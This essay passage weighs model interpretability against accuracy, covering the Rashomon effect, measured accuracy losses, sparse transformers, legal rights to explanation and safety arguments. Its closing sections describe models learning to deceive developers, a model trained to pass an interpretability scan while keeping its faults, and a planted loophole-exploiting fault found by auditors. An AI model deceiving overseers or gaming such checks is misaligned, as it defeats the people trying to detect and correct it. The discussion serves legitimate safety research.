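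Rudin's general argument does concern complexity. For many datasets, a large number of different models are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set is all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

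*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the argument. Every possible model can be pictured as a point on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. If every point on the map is within 10 km of a simple model, then any circle with a radius of 10 km contains a simple model. So if the region of accurate models is large enough to contain such a circle, at least one model is both simple and accurate. If the region contains several separate circles of that size, it contains several such models.

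The argument requires that simple models can do nearly everything the complex ones can, and that the region of accurate models is large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova and colleagues, proposes that the region is often large because of noise, the part of an outcome that cannot be predicted from the data.

If 100 borrowers have identical records, and 80 repay while 20 do not because they fall ill or lose their jobs, no model can predict more than 80 of the outcomes correctly. A complex model could memorise which 20 failed to repay, but that would make its predictions worse for new borrowers. Analysts who notice this problem use only simpler models, and a larger share of those perform nearly as well as the best among them.

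The argument is much weaker for problems without noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a complicated function that fully determines the right answers. Chess is such a case, because whether a position is winning doesn't depend on luck, but a few rules about the pieces won't predict it well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) also accepts that the effect may be weaker without noise. The theory therefore predicts little or no loss of accuracy for things like loans and rearrests, but possibly a large loss for tasks like chess.

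### Measured losses on tables of data

Most comparisons use tables in which each row is a person or object and each column is a fact about it. They often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a lender's model gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.5 to two borrowers who later default, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three who repay. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing at random gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of correct decisions also depends on where the lender sets the cut-off, so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of decisions are right.

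In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared models on public datasets covering subjects such as diabetes, spam and wine. Four kinds of black-box model had an average AUC of 0.917. An interpretable model that fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the curves' values reached 0.900, and a simple linear model reached 0.883. The interpretable model therefore ranked 10.0% of pairs of cases from different classes in the wrong order, compared with 8.3% for the black boxes. That is a difference of 1.7 percentage points, or about a fifth more errors.

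Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions, in which the effect of one fact depends on another. A large loan may be risky for someone with an irregular income but safe for someone with a steady salary. A model that adds up separate curves has to give the large loan the same number of points in both cases. An interpretable model that allowed a few pairs of facts to interact might close some of the gap, but there would be more charts to read.

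A hospital study found a slightly larger difference. Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use a points score to judge which patients are likely to fall. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, kept the score's form but used a program to choose better points. They required that no risk factor lower the score and that a worse level of a factor never earn fewer points than a milder one. The AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, reached 0.94. With the cut-off at six points, both the old and new scores caught 95% of high-risk patients, but the share of low-risk patients wrongly flagged fell from 46% to 33%.

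Some of XGBoost's remaining advantage may not be real. Falls are rare, partly because nurses prevent them, so the researchers mostly defined high-risk patients as those who consistently received several intensive precautions. A model can therefore do well by predicting what nurses do, even where nurses misjudge the risk. When the researchers varied the number of precautions that counted as high risk, the interpretable score's performance declined less than XGBoost's.

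The loss from using an interpretable system can also be concentrated in a small share of cases, which an average doesn't show. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that handled 93.5% of them with interpretable rules. The average cost of its decisions was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from a less certain group that made up 14.2% of the kidneys. Relative to XGBoost's overall average cost, the extra cost was about 43% per kidney in that group and 3.5% per kidney in the rest. If XGBoost made the decisions for the uncertain group, the overall extra cost would fall to about 3%, and most kidneys would still be allocated by rules that people can understand.

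### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ways of predicting heart disease from survey answers. An explainable boosting machine, which also adds up readable curves, scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost. The best black box, a large model pretrained on many tables, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference below 0.005 as unimportant.

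The paper's title refers to facts that give away the answer. If a survey asks whether someone takes heart medication, any model can use the reply to "predict" heart disease. Including such questions can raise a score far more than changing the model, so readers should check which questions a high-scoring black box used.

In this case the interpretable model was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best black-box model took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

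Rudin reports a similar result from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Her team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She says the interpretable models were as accurate as the black boxes.

Two other papers from 2026 report gains. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained neural networks on three medical datasets and used a program modelled on evolution to find short sets of rules that imitated them. The rules sometimes outperformed the networks, especially on patients with unusual measurements. The researchers think the rules kept the general patterns and dropped the noise, an explanation that fits Semenova and colleagues' argument. But the networks had only two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, so the result is weak evidence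 about large networks.

Li's gain is harder to count as evidence for interpretable models. In Li's system, one language-model agent writes explanations of the patterns in the data, a second uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the two don't match. It was more accurate than the other methods at predicting which customers would leave, how long patients would survive and which links people would click. However, Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true patterns in the data, not if it describes what caused the output. Li shows that written explanations can improve predictions, but the agent making the predictions is still an opaque language model, and Li doesn't show that a person can follow how the system makes them.

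### Why the loss varies so much

How much accuracy an explainable model gives up depends mostly on the type of data. Columns such as age and income mean something to people, and a simple model can use them directly. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a model for images has to build its own features. Rudin describes a partial solution, a network that compares parts of a bird photograph with typical examples of a head or a wing and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on, though harder to train. Users can see which parts it matched, but the similarity scores still come from a deep network.

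The measured loss also depends on how simple the model has to be. CORELS finds the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The analyst sets λ (lambda), the amount of error worth accepting to remove one rule. The program adds λ for each rule to a list's error rate and selects the list with the lowest total. Suppose a list of five rules gets 10% of cases wrong and a list of three gets 11% wrong. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.15 and 0.14, so the program selects the three-rule list. With λ at 0.001, they are 0.105 and 0.113, so it selects the five-rule list. The first setting loses some accuracy because the analyst wanted a shorter list.

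*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) measured this kind of choice across 55 datasets. Its model, KernelICL, bases each prediction on similar past cases, which the user can inspect. At the most accurate settings, a prediction rested on the equivalent of 11–29% of the past cases, so a user with 1,000 past cases would have to read at least 110 of them to check one prediction. Using fewer cases makes checking practical but lowers accuracy. Even with fewer cases, the model was about five percentage points more accurate than the standard method of looking up similar cases, because a neural network had learned which cases to treat as similar. How the network judges similarity remains opaque, as with the bird photographs.

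A short model can still confuse people who don't understand the facts it uses. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each fact in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smoking. The researchers kept the five facts that people understood best from the ten most useful in each dataset, and report that the models remained accurate. They have not yet tested whether users find the resulting explanations clearer, so this is early evidence.

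Expert labour explains much of the remaining variation. Someone has to decide what would make a model readable in a given field, and finding the best simple model can be a very hard computing problem. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical points score by hand before an algorithm helped. Training can also take longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. A team without the time or training for this work may conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate, when it has only tried poor ones.

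### What a readable language model costs

The loss is much larger for language models. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and nobody expects a short list of rules to be enough to generate an essay. Researchers who want a language model whose workings people can understand have to simplify the network itself.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Setting a weight to zero removes a connection. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has connections to a great many others. In the most extreme of the trained models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

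To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, then counted the connections left. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detected a quotation mark and another indicated its type. A later step copied the type from the opening mark to the end of the text. This small circuit still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the network failed at the task without it.

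The researchers measured capability by how well a model predicted the next token. Among models of equal capability, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. But for a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made its predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reversed part of this decline and also made the network more readable.

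The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal capability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. At that rate, matching an ordinary model that cost $1 million to train with a sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The researchers also struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large language models have billions.

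Better methods or chips may reduce this disadvantage. The researchers also reported early results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, which might let people read parts of an existing model without replacing it. If individual neurons in ordinary models are as understandable as Cammarata's audits suggest, developers may have less need to train sparse models to get readable neurons, though ordinary models would still have far more connections to trace. For now, a fully readable language model would be much weaker than an ordinary one.

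### Accuracy after a person has used the model

All these comparisons measure models working alone. When a person makes the final decision, the accuracy of that decision also depends on how many of the model's mistakes the person corrects, and how many of its right answers the person changes to wrong ones:

final accuracy = a + (1 − a)d − af

Here, a is the model's accuracy, d is the share of its errors that the user corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the user changes to wrong ones. The table uses invented figures for a black box and for an interpretable model that is two percentage points less accurate.

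| | Model alone (a) | Errors corrected (d) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 92% | 10% | 2% | 91.0% |
| Interpretable model, careful users | 90% | 40% | 3% | 91.3% |
| Interpretable model, overconfident users | 90% | 40% | 10% | 85.0% |

In the second row, users can see the model's reasoning and catch four times as many of its errors, which slightly more than makes up for its lower accuracy. In the third row, they catch as many errors but also overrule many more right answers, as the overconfident allocators at Tapestry may have done. The interpretable model is the better choice only if users overrule less than about 3.4% of its right answers.

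An organisation can measure d and f by giving its own staff cases with known answers. A readable model will not necessarily raise d. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its biggest mistake. Explanations can also help by lowering f. In the experiment with law-school admission questions, about two-thirds of the improvement came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

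A fourth option, not shown in the table, is to use the black box with nobody checking it. This would be right 92% of the time, more often than any combination in the table. Users improve on a model's accuracy only if (1 − a)d > af, that is, if d ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a). If the model is right 90% of the time, the rate at which they correct its errors must be more than nine times the rate at which they spoil its right answers. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio must be more than 99, so users who spoil 1% of its right answers must correct more than 99% of its errors to improve the result.

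## Arguments for putting explainability ahead of capability

Many organisations would make the most accurate decisions by using the most accurate black box and not letting staff overrule it. Some people would still give up accuracy for an explanation, or hold back more capable AI until researchers understand it better. Some argue that people will not use what they cannot understand. Others argue that anyone seriously affected by a decision deserves reasons for it, or that nobody can count on powerful AI to be safe without knowing how it works.

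### The argument from adoption

The argument from adoption runs as follows:

1. AI does good only if people use it, and use it well.
2. People avoid or misuse AI that they cannot understand.
3. Developers should therefore make AI explainable, even if it becomes less accurate.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend a version of this for medicine. They point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though following it would bring better results. According to the studies they cite, this aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. Hatherley and colleagues add that designers must take doctors' preference for interpretable systems into account, even if it is only a prejudice, because a system has no benefit if doctors don't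 use it.

Wider use of an interpretable system could outweigh a loss of accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time working alone, 90% with a black box, and 88% with an interpretable system. If nine in ten doctors use the interpretable system and the rest work alone, average accuracy is 87.2%. The black box gives a higher average only if more than 72% of doctors use it.

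The weak point is the claim that people avoid what they cannot understand, because usefulness seems to matter more to adoption than understanding. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its launch in 2022, and none of them could follow how it produced its answers. The allocators at Tapestry followed the opaque model more often than the readable one, and people running the imaginary bread shop followed the AI less once they knew how it worked. Among the hospital radiologists, one department relied on its tool and another mostly ignored it, although neither tool gave reasons.

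The argument that AI must be explainable to be adopted works for some regulated and professional uses, but not for AI in general. A doctor has more at stake than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe, and may have to defend a decision later. The law also sometimes rules out opaque models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of mortgage assessments in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Lenders must be able to explain these decisions, and Amodei says Anthropic hopes to sell interpretability to industries like this.

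It is also limited as a defence of explainability, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation will do as well as a faithful one if the aim is only to get people to use a system.

Hatherley and colleagues avoid this problem by also claiming that an accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps only if the doctor interprets it properly and the patient gets suitable treatment. They cite a study in which some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas. They would examine these areas themselves, so they did not need the AI to be very accurate.

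But interpretable systems can also be accurate without improving patients' health, and the experiments on explanations show that people can use these systems badly too. Hatherley and colleagues accept that often no one will know in advance which kind of system would help patients more. They base their case on how people respond to algorithms, not on a trial in which patients did better with a less accurate system that doctors could understand.

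### Whether proven reliability is enough

The main opponent of putting explainability first is the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that a blanket preference for simpler models in medicine is "simply a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models put patients at risk. As Hatherley and colleagues report, London points out that doctors already rely on treatments they do not understand. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

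Medical history also shows that a good explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. The theory was easy to follow, but clinical trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

London and his critics disagree less than this language suggests. Both object to blanket preferences, London to one for simple models and Hatherley and colleagues to one for accurate models. They differ mainly on what a hospital should do before anyone has compared the two kinds of model in practice.

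Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out what would justify believing an opaque system. They call their view computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Take an AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The evidence for its reliability would include:

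- comparisons of its output with known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether its results depend on arbitrary features of the model
- its record of success and failure in earlier use
- the judgement of experts

They also argue against relying on post-hoc explanations. If a second program explains what the first one did, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, and if that program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem again. The argument works well against a surrogate model or a heat map, but not against an interpretable model such as the lender's scorecard, which needs no second program to explain it.

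Reliability tests can also miss a serious mistake when the test data contain the same flaw as the training data. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

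A doctor who reads in an interpretable model that asthma lowers the risk of death can realise that something is wrong. Defenders of black boxes can correctly reply that the network predicted who dies under normal care, which is what it was trained to do, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question without testing it for that purpose. But the proper test would involve sending some patients with asthma home, and it is much safer for a doctor to find the problem by reading the model.

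A system's reliability can also decline over time, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a diagnostic system that learns to expect severe cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the system keeps diagnosing severe cancer there, and some patients have operations they do not need. The doctors may never notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Regular testing would help only if someone could find out which patients did not need treatment.

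*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) proposes a condition for trusting an opaque method. It considers the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes. The telescopes collect data faster than astronomers can analyse it, so an image published in 2024 used data from 2018. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should trust it only where other methods can independently check the results. They also argue that where such checks exist, there is little need for the method to be interpretable.

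People can reasonably treat similar black boxes differently if the outputs of one are easier to check. If an AI flags a mole as possibly cancerous, a laboratory can examine the tissue, but a lender has no similar way to check its predictions about the applicants it refuses.

Even a reliable result does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an AI that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both want to avoid harm and may believe the AI, but they disagree about which risk is worse.

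Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors and patients should discuss the choice of treatment, and that an AI should list several options instead of recommending one. Véliz and colleagues object that an opaque system may already have made part of that choice. If it ranks chemotherapy first, the patient cannot tell whether the ranking puts a longer life ahead of less pain, and so cannot tell whether they disagree with it. Developers could partly solve this by reporting expected survival and side effects separately, without making the model interpretable.

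### What people affected by a decision deserve

Patients usually want the same thing as their doctors, which is for the diagnosis to be right. A loan applicant and a lender have different interests, and the lender may be satisfied with a model whose mistakes fall on other people. This is the starting point for an argument that does not depend on whether explanations improve results on average:

1. People should be able to contest a decision that seriously harms them.
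2. To contest it, they need to know the grounds for it.
3. An opaque model cannot supply those grounds.
4. Organisations should therefore use interpretable models for such decisions, even if they are less accurate.

High accuracy does not answer this argument, because a model that is usually right can still be wrong about the person complaining. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications. A black box gets 95% right and an interpretable model 93%, and half of each model's mistakes are wrongful refusals. The black box wrongly refuses 250 people and the interpretable model 350. If the interpretable model's reasons allow 40% of those 350 to win an appeal, only 210 remain wrongly refused.

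The lender still makes more mistakes in total with the interpretable model, 560 compared with 500, because nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received. Here the applicants' interest in a fair hearing conflicts with the lender's interest in accuracy. The example assumes that nobody wins an appeal against the black box, which may be too pessimistic.

People can sometimes contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for another test. A loan applicant who gets a list of the data the lender used can spot a payment wrongly recorded as missed and ask the lender to rerun the model with the correct information.

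The claim that an opaque model cannot supply grounds is also too strong, because the lender can change the facts in an application, run the model again and report which changes would have led to approval. This describes the model's behaviour correctly even though nobody has followed its computation. Changing one fact at a time can miss the real causes, as in the earlier example of the postcode and the missed payment. But a computer could also test every pair of facts, since 200 facts about an applicant make only 19,900 pairs.

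An explanation of what would have changed a lending decision does not tell applicants whether the model was right to use the facts it used. For that they need a justification, such as evidence that people with recent missed payments are less likely to repay. The lender has to provide this whether or not the model is readable. The argument therefore supports a duty to give faithful, usable reasons, and supports a ban on black boxes only where an organisation cannot give such reasons in any other way.

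### Whether AI faces a double standard

Human decisions are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that people who demand to see inside an algorithm expect more of it than they do of a judge or a loan officer. People often do not know what influenced their decisions, and they are good at making up reasons afterwards. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds, approve the loan and sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason.

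Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and write that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. But they want the explanation to give the kind of reasons that people give each other, such as that an applicant's debts were too high. They consider an account of a network's weights and layers neither necessary nor helpful.

The public seems to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Emma Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions.

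Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, think a double standard of transparency for algorithms and humans can be justified. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. One could say that the flight software pushed the nose down because it "believed" the nose was too high. But engineers most need to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which had failed, and this everyday explanation leaves that out.

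They add that people can redesign software but cannot rewire a brain, and so bear more responsibility for how software works. They treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, for example if that standard would prevent the use of a powerful but opaque system that could bring a breakthrough.

The crash is good evidence that investigators sometimes need to know about a system's design, but it is weaker evidence about deep networks. The flight software followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could read them. The full design of a deep network would not give them comparable rules to read. Engineers could also have found the fault without an explanation by testing what happened when the sensor failed.

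In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill gives another reason for treating people and AI differently. Human minds are all opaque in much the same way, they change slowly, and people have thousands of years of experience with their failings. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so the hidden part of their reasoning may lead to decisions that no person would make. For example, an AI might discriminate in a way that nobody thinks to look for, whereas a human official's prejudices are at least familiar.

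Hill's argument for holding machines to a stricter standard would apply equally to a new kind of human whose thinking was as varied and unfamiliar, so it does not depend on their being machines. It also implies that the case for a stricter standard weakens as people gain experience with a particular system. How much danger the unfamiliar part poses is an empirical question, and Hill mostly relies on other writers for the claim that the danger is serious.

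Some philosophers also point out that giving reasons can change how people behave. A loan officer who tells one applicant that missed payments matter most will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. A program that writes explanations for a network's outputs puts no such pressure on the network.

An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate about constitutional law, recommends keeping the existing human standard for decisions by public agencies. An agency would have to give the same kind of reasons in ordinary language as it does now. It would also remain fully responsible for the decision whether or not it had used AI, so it could not blame the algorithm, as Apple's representatives reportedly did. The risk is that an official follows the AI and then writes a respectable justification that had nothing to do with the outcome, much as the data analysts repeated an AI's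 arguments in their reports without mentioning the AI.

### What EU law grants

EU law gives people a right to explanations without requiring anyone to understand the model completely. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

The Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she could not be relied on to pay. The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far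 different data would have changed the result.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The ruling therefore deals mainly with secrecy and with explanations that ordinary people cannot understand. A company with a deep network can comply by testing how changes to the data affect the result, as long as its explanation is faithful.

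*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a gap in the GDPR right to an explanation. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a doctor normally makes the final decision about a patient. Human oversight is meant to protect the patient, yet it can weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. In December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed the gap for credit by ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

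Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include many used for credit scoring, recruitment, education and public benefits.

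Ankolekar writes that the Act gives patients a legal basis for demanding transparency, but Article 86 probably covers less of medicine than this suggests. It applies to uses listed in one annex of the Act, including emergency triage. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, and Article 86 does not cover that category.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but the right it grants depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it would be uncertain how far people could use that right until the postponed rules applied.

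Neither law specifies what makes an explanation meaningful to a patient. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose AI gives a lung nodule an 87% chance of being cancerous, along with a heat map. When the patient asks why, the radiologist cannot answer. Ankolekar suggests that patients mostly need to know the system's recommendation, its confidence level, where it tends to fail, and what the alternatives are. A hospital can provide all of that for a black box if someone has tested it properly.

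### The argument from safety

People who worry about the most capable AI systems want a different kind of explanation, one that allows specialists to find dangerous faults before they cause harm. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Tests cover only the cases that testers try.
2. Failures become more costly as AI becomes more capable and people rely on it more.
3. Looking inside a model could reveal faults that tests miss, but this ability lags behind capability.
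4. Developers should therefore slow the growth of capability, or put more resources into understanding models.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. A model that fails dangerously once in a million uses would probably pass a test of 100,000 cases, but at 100 million uses a day it would fail about 100 times daily. Even a much larger test would help only if its cases resembled those in actual use.

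In *Intellectual Debt*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019) named the wider problem, which is that people often find out that something works before they know why. For example, the official information sheet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Using such an answer is like taking out a loan, because people benefit immediately and can find the explanation later. Machine learning produces such answers in many fields, so the debt grows quickly.

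One danger is that people cannot predict how a system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. They also made a plastic turtle that the system classified as a rifle from every angle. The system had been very accurate on ordinary pictures, so people had no reason to expect these errors.

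Another danger comes from systems that affect each other. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon offered an ordinary book about flies for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. A $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

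The bookselling example shows the danger, but also the limits of explainability. Each program followed a rule that anyone could understand, yet the result was absurd. Someone looking at both programs together, or a simple limit on the price, could have prevented it.

Zittrain wants society to keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look for explanations where the stakes are highest. He suggests, for example, that companies deposit their data and algorithms with academic institutions once their systems are in wide public use. He does not argue that people should stop using unexplained answers or hold back all AI until theory catches up. Refusing a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works would be foolish, and an unexplained pizza recipe does no harm.

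### Amodei's race and its deadlines

Amodei's more urgent argument is that a model might learn in training to deceive people, and its behaviour would then be poor evidence of its intentions. Amodei compares testing a model for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but nobody should depend on it.

The long-term aim is something like an MRI scan for AI models that would reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive or seek power. Amodei wants to keep the scan separate from training, because a model trained until its scan looked healthy might learn to pass the scan while still having the problems.

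The essay reports an early trial in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The trial shows that the tools can help find a planted fault, but not that they were necessary or that they would help find one nobody had planted.

In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was willing to bet strongly that it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

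By Amodei's estimates, powerful AI could arrive three to nine years before a dependable way to examine it. He hopes that export controls on chips will give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to catch up on interpretability. Even the full two years would not cover the low estimate of three. The plan works only if capability grows more slowly than he feared, interpretability matures faster than he expects, or a partial examination of a model proves good enough.

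Anthropic's deadline has not yet passed, but the results published by December 2026 fall well short of the goal. Labelled neurons have helped auditors somewhat, but researchers still understand very little of how a leading model works as a whole. Capability has grown about as fast as Amodei feared, at least in mathematics.

In 2025, Amodei described the great majority of neurons in language models as an incoherent mixture of concepts. If Cammarata and others are right that most neurons have one main function, researchers have an easier starting point than he thought. But explainability has also become more urgent, because the reasoning traces of Anthropic's newer models reveal less.

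### Slowing capability and funding interpretability

People who accept the argument from safety can either ask developers to delay more capable models or ask for more money and researchers for interpretability while capability continues to grow. The main objections apply much more strongly to delay than to extra funding and staff.

Interpretability research may not succeed in time, and may never explain a model completely. If developers had to wait until they fully understood a model, they might wait indefinitely, and a fully readable language model would currently cost far more than an ordinary one of the same ability. A delay would need to end on a more modest condition, such as a scan that finds most planted faults in blind tests. The uncertainty matters less for funding, because partial success is still useful. Amodei argues that every advance improves the chance of finding problems.

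Delay also deprives people of the benefits of better AI. Suppose a two-year delay holds back medical advances that would have saved 1,000 lives a year. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the risk of a disaster killing a million people by more than 0.2 percentage points. The choice is easy for someone who thinks that such a disaster is fairly likely and that researchers would make good use of the two years, but not for someone who doubts either. Nobody has a reliable way to measure these probabilities, so people who accept the same facts about opacity continue to disagree.

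Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on what developers delay. Holding back a narrow tool for reading scans would lose its benefits and do little to prevent an accident with a powerful general-purpose model.

If one company pauses and its competitors carry on, the most capable model may come from a company that cares less about safety. Amodei doubts that any slowdown is possible, even among companies in democratic countries, because so much money is at stake. As the head of a leading AI company, he has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but competition between companies and countries is a real obstacle. Funding more interpretability research raises less of this problem, because a company can do it while continuing to compete. Amodei also favours a law requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability, but thinks it too early to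 require the tests themselves.

Another objection, which applies mainly to funding, is that money spent on interpretability may speed up the capability it was meant to catch up with, because understanding a model can help developers improve it. On a small scale, being able to see what a model was doing helped Rudin's team make better predictions about the New York electrical grid. Amodei presents interpretability as a commercial advantage and urges competitors to invest in it for that reason.

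Funders can partly deal with this by choosing what to pay for. Companies already have a reason to fund work that improves their products, so public money could go to work they have less reason to fund, such as blind tests of whether outside auditors can find planted faults. Companies with closed models would have to give the auditors access.

Funding still leaves room to slow down later. Amodei thinks a slowdown would be barely possible if compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. A scan showing that a model was planning to deceive its developers would persuade many people who are unconvinced by theoretical arguments. A scan that found no problems should reassure them only if the same method had already found most of the faults that other people had hidden to test it.
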